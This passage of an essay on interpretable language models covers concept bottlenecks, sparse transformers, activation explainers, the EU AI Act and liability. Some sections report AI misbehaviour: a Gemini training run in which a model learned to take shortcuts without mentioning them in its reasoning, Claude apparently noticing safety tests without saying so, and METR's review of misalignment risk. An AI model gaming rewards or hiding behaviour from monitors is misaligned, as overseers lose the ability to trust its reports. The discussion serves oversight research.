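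They built this version on Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and used each dataset's categories as the concepts. To test it, they turned up one concept neuron and checked whether the generated text was about that concept. They also measured perplexity, or how poorly another language model predicts the text. A perplexity of 13 is like guessing among 13 equally likely tokens at every step, and a lower figure usually means more fluent text.

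| Dataset | Named concepts | Text matched the chosen concept | Perplexity, concept model | Perplexity, ordinary Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 82% | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 95% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| News | 4 | 85% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 76% | 37.6 | 41.5 |

Without the training against the classifier, the text matched the chosen concept only 21 to 69 per cent of the time. Perplexity for Yelp reviews is nearly double that of the ordinary model, though Sun and colleagues consider the perplexities similar because broken text can score around 500. None of these tests measures whether the model can still answer questions or write code. Sun and colleagues base their claim to be within 1 per cent of ordinary models on classification and on recognising concepts in a prompt.

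Someone inspecting this model can see how much the "sport" neuron raised the probability of each word in a sports report. But information about who played and who won must pass through the unnamed neurons, and the eight billion parameters that determine when the "sport" neuron switches on are as hard to understand as before.

### Steerling-8B and Clarity

Guide Labs, a San Francisco startup with $9.3 million in seed funding, built a far larger bottleneck into a model it trained from scratch. It released the model in February 2026 and described it in Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026). Steerling produces text in blocks of 64 tokens, filling in the positions it is most confident about first. At each position it splits its internal representation into three parts:

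- about 33,000 "known" concepts, which the company labelled in advance;
- about 100,000 "discovered" concepts, which the model formed during training and which have no labels;
- a remainder for whatever the concepts leave out.

The score of each possible token is then a plain sum,

score = known concepts + discovered concepts + remainder,

so a user can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed and can turn it up or down without retraining.

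Guide Labs trained Steerling on 1.35 trillion tokens. Training took about 7 × 10²² arithmetic operations, by the common rule of thumb of six per parameter per token. The company reports that Steerling scored higher on average than Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B across seven benchmarks, with less training computation. This result shows that a concept model can match small models from 2023. It does not show how much the concept layer reduces performance, because the models also differ in data and training method.

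Guide Labs says that over 84 per cent of the contribution to each token's score comes from concepts, but this includes unlabelled ones. *Can You See What's Inside?* (Morishige, 2026), an engineer's account of running Steerling on a desktop machine, reports that labelled concepts alone accounted for only 7 to 18 per cent per token in the sentence "Python is a popular programming language". The leading concept for "popular" was the expected "popular, famous", while the leading one for "Python" concerned data types. One sentence is a very small test, but if it is typical, most of what passes through the bottleneck is unlabelled.

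A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises another doubt. Because Guide Labs trained the model to match concept labels, the poster suspects that it could look interpretable while the concepts have no real effect on its output. The concepts' contributions are terms in the sum that produces each token, which partly answers this doubt. Morishige also found that turning up a concept for landlord and tenant law changed the model's advice about renting a flat from location and transport to eviction. But the arithmetic can't guarantee that a label correctly describes what its number represents, as the "overpriced" neuron showed.

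Morishige found Steerling slow, at 1.5 to 3 tokens a second, partly because of his hardware. The model could handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, against at least 128,000 for frontier models. Turning a concept up too far made it repeat itself. In March 2026 he could find no independent benchmarks of it.

In June the company launched Clarity, a chatbot based on a version of Steerling trained to follow instructions. Plant and Guo (2026) explain in *Introducing Clarity* that a user can click on a piece of an answer to see its main concepts and the most similar passages in the training data. Similarity does not show that those passages caused the answer, because the model might have written the same words without them. In one demonstration, Clarity described a computer scientist as a man, and the description became gender-neutral after the user suppressed the concept "Person-Role Nouns". Plant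 and Guo conclude that people can be more confident in using the chatbot for hiring, but a change of pronouns in one description does not show that the model would rank job applicants fairly.

They also concede that rewording a prompt can often have the same effect as amplifying a concept. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, cite a benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. Suppression may be a better selling point, because prompting a model to avoid a subject is less dependable. Clarity opened as an invitation-only research preview. Guide Labs was looking for partner companies and named no customers.

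### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make a model's whole calculation readable, not just its last step. Each neuron in an ordinary model connects to thousands of others. If each had only a few connections, it would be harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons, and a person could trace the connections one by one. The researchers' method has four steps.

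1. They train a small transformer, the usual design for a language model, on Python code. After each training step they keep the largest weights and set the rest to zero. The limit tightens during training until, in the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is left.
2. They choose a simple task with two possible answers, such as whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark.
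3. A program searches for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that can do the task while every other part stays frozen at its average value. The circuit has to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent.
4. They remove only the circuit from the full model and check that it can no longer do the task well.

Across 20 such tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. A later component uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

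The team also worked out how a model decides whether a list of numbers should end with one closing bracket or two. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the earlier tokens and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and gets one closing bracket. A nested list with two opening brackets has an average of 0.2 and gets two closing brackets. But after 40 tokens, the nested list's average is only 2/40, or 0.05, so the model wrongly gives it only one closing bracket.

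Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit, then confirmed it on long lists. They also made the model fail by putting extra opening brackets in a comment before the list. The long lists caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability too. The confirmed prediction is the strongest evidence that the circuits are readable, because the researchers found a fault by reading the model, as the developers of the pneumonia model did with asthma.

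However, the team explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher roughly a day. The main parts of the bracket circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the explanation had another 1,217. The team doubts that anyone could have traced the circuit without already knowing its task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later examined single weights instead of circuits and found that people could explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary ones. But a weight can be part of many circuits, so explaining it means covering more than one task.

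A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability, both to train and to run. If an ordinary model cost $10 million to train, a sparse equivalent would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. This is partly because AI chips are built to multiply full grids of numbers, so they save little when most of the entries are zero. Better software might narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues say their models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability. They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

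They therefore see sparse models mainly as a way of studying ordinary ones. In an early test, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an ordinary model and back. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They suggest building a sparse counterpart of a frontier model for a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, which would take far less work than explaining everything the frontier model does.

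### Studying ordinary models after training

Leading laboratories mostly train their models without these constraints and try to interpret them afterwards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has spent several years on tools that break activations into simpler features and trace how these affect one another. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that such tools "don't speak for themselves", because their output is also complex.

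Its newer method produces ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The first receives an activation from the model under study and writes a description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to recreate the activation:

activation → description → recreated activation.

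Training rewards the pair when the recreated activation is close to the original. This works without a set of correct descriptions, which nobody has. According to an outside summary, also titled *Natural Language Autoencoders*, some descriptions indicated that Claude suspected it was in a safety test but had not said so in its answers. This matters to developers because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every evaluation.

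However, a description can earn the reward without being true. It could include a false detail that doesn't worsen the reconstruction, or training could lead the two models to use words differently from how a reader would understand them. The model that writes the descriptions is also a black box. Its descriptions are after-the-fact explanations and, like those in lending, need to be checked against the model they explain, for instance by changing an activation and seeing whether the output changes as the description implies.

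### How readable ordinary neurons already are

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, has challenged the assumption that ordinary networks are too tangled to interpret. It made the general case in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, and followed it on November 10, 2026 with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters that was not designed to be interpretable.

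The team found that only a few neurons matter at any moment. When it removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations each time the model ran, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. The team also found that most neurons have a single role or one that clearly dominates. To identify these roles, it traced which other neurons activate each neuron and which use its output, instead of just comparing the texts that activate it. This can show that inputs that look unrelated serve the same purpose.

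Third, short descriptions written by AI agents predict what neurons do. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In the most demanding test, the team switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that replacing the strong activations could have repaired.

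These results are impressive for an ordinary model, but less complete than they sound. Random text is an easy comparison, because a neuron that responds to Colorado is easier to predict against a random page than against a page about Utah. The descriptions also work best when neurons fire strongly. Tigges and colleagues argue that strong firings account for most of a neuron's effect, but a rare or weak response could still matter in an unusual case. They also accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles. The 73 per cent success rate for replacing one neuron may not hold when thousands are replaced at once, because the errors could add up.

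The July study of single weights found that most weights in an ordinary model are hard to explain. This does not necessarily contradict Goodfire's result, because the two studies measured different things and the July study used a much smaller ordinary model. People may be able to describe what a neuron does without being able to explain each connection that makes it do so.

If Goodfire is right, and researchers can describe the neurons of a model that has already been trained, developers would have little reason to choose a special design that needs 100 times the computation or has a mostly unlabelled concept layer. But a description of every neuron would still not make the model as readable as an insurance formula. A reviewer can work out any customer's price from a factor table, but would still have to find out how the neurons in a huge catalogue combine in each answer.

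After-the-fact methods have also had modest practical results. Orgad and colleagues describe growing concern that interpretability research has not changed how people build or use models, though they cite Anthropic's analysis of activations during a safety audit of Claude as a useful application. Most methods need direct access to a model's weights and activations, so outsiders can use them on Qwen, but only the owners can use them on the frontier models whose safety worries people most.

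### Written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers encouraged this because it improved performance on hard problems. Each written step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can build on its earlier work. The readability of these steps is a by-product of getting the work done, as it was with the cardboard scorecards that clerks added up by hand.

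A language model's written reasoning gives people a partial view of how it reached its answer. When a problem needs many steps, the model may have to write some of them down, and a reader can check those. But the model still calculates each token through unreadable layers, where it can use information that never appears in the text. So the written reasoning, unlike the points added up on a scorecard, isn't guaranteed to be how the model reached its answer.

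Training can also make the text less revealing. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on October 13, 2026, Google described a run in which its penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google reported that shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who monitored only the text would have missed that rise and thought the penalty was working.

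Suppose a successful shortcut earns a reward of 1, but a penalty reduces this to 0.5 if the model mentions the shortcut in its reasoning. Training strengthens whatever earns more reward, so it favours taking the shortcut without mentioning it, even though the developer wanted to discourage the shortcut.

A concept bottleneck could fail in the same way. If a developer penalised Steerling whenever a labelled concept such as "deception" became active, training might move the same information into the unlabelled concepts or the remainder. The labelled concepts would then show less deception without any improvement in the model's behaviour. Google cites its accident to illustrate why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer who follows that policy can still penalise the shortcut itself, but only if they can detect it in what the model does.

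## Whether law, liability or markets could favour transparent language models

No law can quickly produce a readable language model that matches the best black boxes, but governments, courts and buyers could create some of the other conditions that kept readable models in use elsewhere. A regulator could refuse unreadable models, as state insurance departments can refuse a pricing formula, or a government could pay for a readable model. Lawsuits and insurance premiums could make unreadable models expensive.

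### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models, which include frontier language models. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a loan or a job, and those that are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. A language model becomes part of a high-risk system only when it is put to such a use, for example when a bank uses one to assess borrowers.

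Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". For deployers, the organisations that use the system, interpreting an output is easier than following the calculation behind it. A bank can interpret a predicted default risk of 30 per cent if it knows that about 30 in 100 such borrowers default and for which kinds of borrower the system's predictions tend to be wrong. The developer must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and maintenance.

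The preamble comes closer to requiring a readable model. *Recital 72*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives opacity and complexity as reasons for the duty and says that the design should let deployers understand how the system works. But a recital only helps courts interpret the articles and creates no duty itself. Article 14, on human oversight, refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available", which seems to include after-the-fact explanations. Article 86 entitles people affected by many high-risk decisions to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A company could meet all these duties with a black-box model, documentation and testing.

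The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. Its developer must then also test it, including with adversarial attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Training Guide Labs' concept model, Steerling, took about 1/140 as many operations as this threshold, so these extra duties don't apply to it, but they wouldn't apply to a black box of the same size either.

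The European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it and order its developer to withdraw it. Like an insurance regulator, it can therefore refuse a frontier model, but the EU AI Act does not let it do so just because nobody can interpret how the model works.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | the Commission's power to enforce those duties |
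| 2 December 2027 | duties for high-risk uses such as lending and hiring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The two later dates come from a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission had wanted the length of the delay to depend on when technical standards were ready, but the final text sets fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models and pointed developers to a code of practice instead.

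The missing standards could in principle define "sufficiently transparent" strictly, but this seems unlikely because companies that already use language models in hiring or lending would strongly oppose a standard that excluded those models. Some lawyers already think the Act demands too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises its demands on high-risk systems as excessive and calls the 2026 changes more cosmetic than real. In the US, bank supervisors excluded generative AI from their new model risk guidance.

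### What METR's reviewers could judge

Some developers voluntarily let outsiders inspect their work. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic committed to doing this whether or not its competitors did. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects to the comparison because METR, the evaluator Amodei cited, has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has.

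METR's work shows what such a review can currently be based on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do serious harm unnoticed), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely given test results and experience with earlier models, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm. None of the eight is that people can follow the models' calculations. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post about the report, calls the claim about covert capabilities the most important.

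Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

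The limits on what models can do are a fragile basis for reassurance, because developers are working to remove them. Once models are capable enough to do serious harm unnoticed, a reviewer will need some other reason to believe that they won't do it.

More testing can supply only part of that reason. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is about

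3 / n.

After a million clean tests, the model could still fail three times in a million, or 300 times a day if it handled 100 million conversations daily. The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. METR (2026), in an earlier review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, warned that alignment tests may be less informative if the model recognises them.

Reading the model could help here, as it helped the pneumonia researchers find the asthma rule, which no accuracy test had revealed. The need for this may also be growing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

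A reviewer who could read a model might still be unable to tell the public what they found. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had much better access, this time to study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A developer would probably protect the details of a readable frontier model in the same way, so outsiders still couldn't see how it worked.

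### Rudin's two mandates

Rudin has proposed two laws that would deal directly with readability. The stronger would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box when such a model exists could count as false advertising. She expects the ban to rule out commercial scores that predict reoffending, and possibly some credit scores, but accepts that applying it too broadly could discourage companies from developing useful products.

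The ban would give outsiders a strong incentive to build readable models, because an equally good one could force a competitor's black box off the market. The black box's seller would have the opposite incentive, because publishing a readable equivalent found by its own researchers would make its product illegal.

The ban would have almost no effect on frontier language models, because it applies only when an equally capable readable model exists, and none does. OpenAI's sparse transformers need so much more computation than ordinary models that few outsiders could afford to try to build one capable enough to trigger the ban.

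A regulator would also have to decide what counts as interpretable. Rudin wants a broad definition adapted to each field, which is sensible when radiologists and loan officers need different things. But a developer could meet a broad definition by adding a layer of labelled concepts to a language model, even if unlabelled parts of the model largely determined its outputs. To prevent this, a regulator could require the labelled concepts to account for a minimum share of each output, and test whether the labels are correct.

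Rudin's weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. The report would measure

gap = performance of the black box − performance of the best readable model found.

If the seller measures the black box honestly, this figure is an upper limit on the performance lost by using a readable model, because a better readable model may exist that nobody has found.

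Companies selling black boxes would have a reason not to search hard for a readable model that performs as well. On the FICO contest data, logistic regression matched boosted trees only after the Duke team had cut the inputs into ranges. A company that wanted to sell the boosted trees could skip that step and truthfully report a gap of 2.9 AUC points. Rudin expects the fear of criticism to keep companies careful, but critics would need access to the data to show that a company had made too little effort. A regulator could require the company to let outside teams submit readable models for testing on data the company keeps private.

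The same language model may sort complaints, draft contracts and write software, so it has no single performance figure to compare, and the duty would have to apply to each use. A hospital could compare a language model that sorts complaints with a concept bottleneck classifier, and the gap might be under one percentage point, as it was for Sun and colleagues on several datasets. It would have nothing to compare with a language model that drafts contracts. The reports would be most useful where an organisation uses a language model for a narrow prediction that a much simpler model could also make. Nobody knows how common this is, and the reports would help people find out.

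### What courts would reward

On October 14, 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida did so in June. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the attorneys general accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

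These allegations concern what ChatGPT told people and what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT. The states could win without showing how the model works, and OpenAI could address many of the complaints with age checks, better responses to users in crisis and more cautious advertising. An interpretable model would help OpenAI's case only if it made the chatbot safer.

Product liability law could, in theory, make companies liable for choosing an opaque design. In many US states, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product unreasonably dangerous. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design. A future plaintiff might argue that an interpretable model was a reasonable alternative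 design.

That plaintiff would have trouble with the costs. Courts often compare the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In the classic formula for negligence, a defendant is at fault if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot causes an expected $50 million of harm a year. A better system for detecting users in crisis would cost $5 million a year and prevent $40 million of that harm. Rebuilding the chatbot as a readable model would cost $5 billion a year and prevent at most the remaining $10 million. The developer would be negligent if it left out the detection system, but not if it kept the black box. The result would change only if a readable design became much cheaper, or if it could prevent a much larger harm that filters and tests would miss.

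The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply by December 9, 2026, covers software and helps injured people prove claims over opaque products. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that one is likely, the court must presume that the product is defective. The developer can then try to rebut that presumption, which would be easier if it could trace an answer through a readable model, though good logs and test results might work nearly as well.

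Readability could also hurt the developer in court. If a user died and the developer's records showed that a concept labelled "self-harm" had been active in thousands of earlier conversations, the family's lawyers would argue that the company could see the danger and did nothing. With an ordinary model, they would have to find other evidence of what the company knew. Legal departments therefore have reason to be wary of such records unless the company also has staff who act on them.

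The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can demand changes without waiting for a private suit. In *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), CBS News reported that the agency was seeking documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

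In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security purposes for five years, after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The order also required Rite Aid to test any similar system it used later, tell customers about it, and stop using it if the company could not control the risks. A readable system would still have needed those tests to satisfy the order.

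### Insurers and their exclusions

Insurers have been more explicit about opacity. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. One underwriter told the newspaper that the models' outputs were "too much of a black box". In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover.

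Verisk's exclusions apply to systems that generate content, whether or not anyone can read them, so a company that used Steerling would lose the same cover as one that used ChatGPT. The exclusions therefore give businesses no reason to choose a readable model. Insurers also worry that if thousands of companies use one language model, a single fault could produce thousands of claims at once. A readable model would carry the same risk unless somebody found the fault first.

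Some insurers cover AI failures and price the cover by the system's results. In 2025 the start-up Armilla offered cover through Lloyd's of London that pays out when an AI product performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. For example, a business could claim if its chatbot was right 95 per cent of the time at the start and only 85 per cent later. An insurer can write such a policy for a black box as long as it can measure the error rate.

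Insurers could still offer a discount for readable models if those models led to fewer or smaller claims. To find out, an insurer would need several years of claims from both readable and black-box models, but hardly anyone uses a readable language model yet. Large developers also have less need of a discount, because they can afford to cover more of their own losses than a start-up can.

### Who would pay for readability

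Banks seem likely customers for transparent language models because they already pay people to review models, but US supervisors do not require them to apply that review to generative AI. A bank can also use language models for customer service and documents while a scorecard or boosted trees make the lending decisions, for which it must give reasons. It then does not need a transparent language model to explain those decisions.

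Hospitals have an even weaker incentive. The FDA's exemption for software that doctors can check rewards tools that link to their sources, which a black box can also do. A start-up with a transparent language model would probably also have to persuade the companies that supply hospitals' records software to include it.

Defence ministries have money and a strong interest in knowing why a system failed. The US defence department's 2020 AI principles include traceability, which requires staff to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and calls for auditable methods and documentation. The department's research agency, DARPA, paid for a large programme on explainable AI. Rudin criticises the programme's announcement for a graph that shows accuracy falling as interpretability rises. The graph has no numbers on its axes and is not based on data. DARPA assumed this trade-off and funded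 much research on explanation, which helped the market for tools that explain black boxes more than the market for interpretable models that could replace them.

Frontier model developers may be the most likely customers for interpretability. Orgad and colleagues point out that retraining a flawed model is expensive and can introduce new faults, while a developer who knows which part causes the problem might be able to repair only that part. Interpretability could also explain failures that persist as models grow, such as made-up facts. If it reliably let developers avoid even one large training run, the savings could fund a lot of research.

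Developers have had little proof of such savings. Orgad and colleagues blame the incentives of researchers, who can publish a new method without showing that anyone can use it. They note that reviewers at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability flagged more than a fifth of the submitted papers as not actionable enough. A developer can also get much of the benefit of a readable design by studying its existing model after training, without giving up any performance. This may be the most serious commercial threat to readable designs, because the customers who care most about readability are also best able to inspect ordinary models.

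### Language models that write scorecards

An organisation can use a black-box language model to help build a scorecard, then use only the scorecard to assess each applicant or patient. The language model suggests inputs, writes rules or adjusts points, and people check the finished scorecard. This could save much of the skilled work that makes readable models expensive to build.

Hollmann, Müller and Hutter (2023) automated part of this work in *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science*. Their program, CAAFE, gives a language model a description of a table and prompts it to suggest new columns that might help with the prediction. For a lender, a new column might be a borrower's debt divided by her income. The model writes code for each column and explains why it might be useful. CAAFE keeps the column only if predictions improve on data held back from training.

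Across 14 datasets, CAAFE raised the average AUC from 0.798 to 0.822, a gain the team likened to that from replacing logistic regression with a random forest on the same data. The main result used TabPFN, a neural network for tables, so the final model was not readable even though CAAFE's columns were. A scorecard could use the same columns, but the study does not show that it would gain as much.

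Some language models can write a predictive model without training data. Knauer and colleagues (2024) asked several of them for decision trees based only on what they had learned from text. On some small tabular datasets, these trees were more accurate than trees fitted to the data. This could help a clinic that has records of only 60 patients, but the clinic would still need some of those records to check that the tree works.

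The approach also extends to text. In *Augmenting Interpretable Models with Large Language Models During Training* (2023), Singh, Askari and colleagues, including Caruana, used a language model to build classifiers that do not need it afterwards. Their linear version works in three steps:

1. The language model turns each short phrase in the training texts into a list of numbers, φ, that represents its meaning.
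2. A program learns one set of weights, w, for those numbers, so that each phrase gets the score w · φ(phrase).
3. The scores go into a table. To classify a new text, the program looks up its phrases and adds their scores.

Suppose a clinic wants to sort patients' messages by urgency. If "chest pain" was common in urgent training messages, it might get a score of +2.1. "Tightness in my chest" might get +1.8 even if it never appeared in training, because the language model gives it numbers similar to those for "chest pain". An ordinary phrase counter would give the unseen phrase no score. A nurse can read the score for each phrase and change it.

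On several text classification tasks, these models beat similar ones built without a language model. The linear version sometimes beat a language model with 6 billion parameters. But it only adds up the contributions of individual phrases, so it cannot distinguish a patient's own chest pain from her father's in a long message. It is suited to sorting and screening messages, but not to answering patients.

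Language models could also help people check readable models. Lengerich, Bordt, Caruana and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the curves of additive models one at a time and asked it to look for effects that contradicted medical knowledge. Because an additive model consists of separate curves, GPT-4 never had to process the whole model at once. This method could make it practical to review Caruana's hospital readmission model, which had more than 4,000 terms. It would not replace a human reviewer, since the language models that NAIC staff tested missed more than half of the flaws in a mock insurance filing.

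A language model could also put a bias it learned in training into the scorecard, such as an entry for postcode that acts as a proxy for race. A reviewer can see that entry and remove it, which is much easier than finding the same bias in a language model that assesses applicants directly. The lender can also give reasons for a refusal by comparing points, as if an analyst had written the scorecard.

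Language models may therefore make readable models more common in lending, insurance and medicine while remaining opaque themselves. None of these studies followed an organisation that used such a model. They show that readable models can become cheaper to build, which removes one obstacle to adoption but leaves those from vendors and existing software.

### Whether a transparent frontier model could be viable

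A readable frontier model would not have to be the best model available. Some buyers might accept one that was a few years behind if it gave them something they could not get otherwise. How far behind it would be depends on how much extra computation the readable design needs. If the effective computation available for training, counting both more chips and better algorithms, grows by the same factor every year, then

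years behind = log(extra computation) / log(yearly growth).

If computation grows fourfold a year, a design that needs four times as much of it would be one year behind. Sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much, so they would be 3.3 to 5 years behind. These estimates are probably too low, because they assume that sparse transformers stay readable as they grow, and Gao and colleagues had trouble with this at far smaller sizes. Buyers would also pay more every time they used the model. An answer that costs one cent to generate with an ordinary model would cost between $1 and $10.

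Steerling's concept layer seems to cost much less, and some customers could accept a model one or two years behind the frontier. Its main weakness is that most of its concepts have no labels. If Guide Labs or a competitor could label nearly all of them correctly and show that the model performs nearly as well as ordinary models of the same size, a government could realistically pay for a larger version. A foundation paid for the Public Safety Assessment in a similar way, though a frontier training run costs far more than a nine-item score, and the model would need replacing as frontier models improved.

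Safety concerns could create demand for transparent language models. METR's reviewers judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low mainly because of what the models could not yet do. If later models can do those things, tests still cannot rule out rare or concealed behaviour, and monitoring gets harder, a regulator with the power to refuse a model might no longer accept tests alone. Developers would then have a reason to pay for readable designs even if users had no interest in them. Similarly, US insurers already file pricing formulas with regulators, though few customers will ever look at them.

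However, a regulator that refused unreadable models today would have to refuse every frontier model and give up their benefits in medicine and research, while companies in other countries could keep building them. Governments would more likely ask for the next best evidence, such as access to a model's activations, descriptions of its neurons and stricter monitoring, all of which developers can provide without changing the design. This evidence should improve if Goodfire is right about how readable ordinary neurons already are. A transparent frontier model therefore looks unlikely to be viable unless its cost falls to a few times that of an ordinary one and inspection after training fails to give regulators enough assurance.
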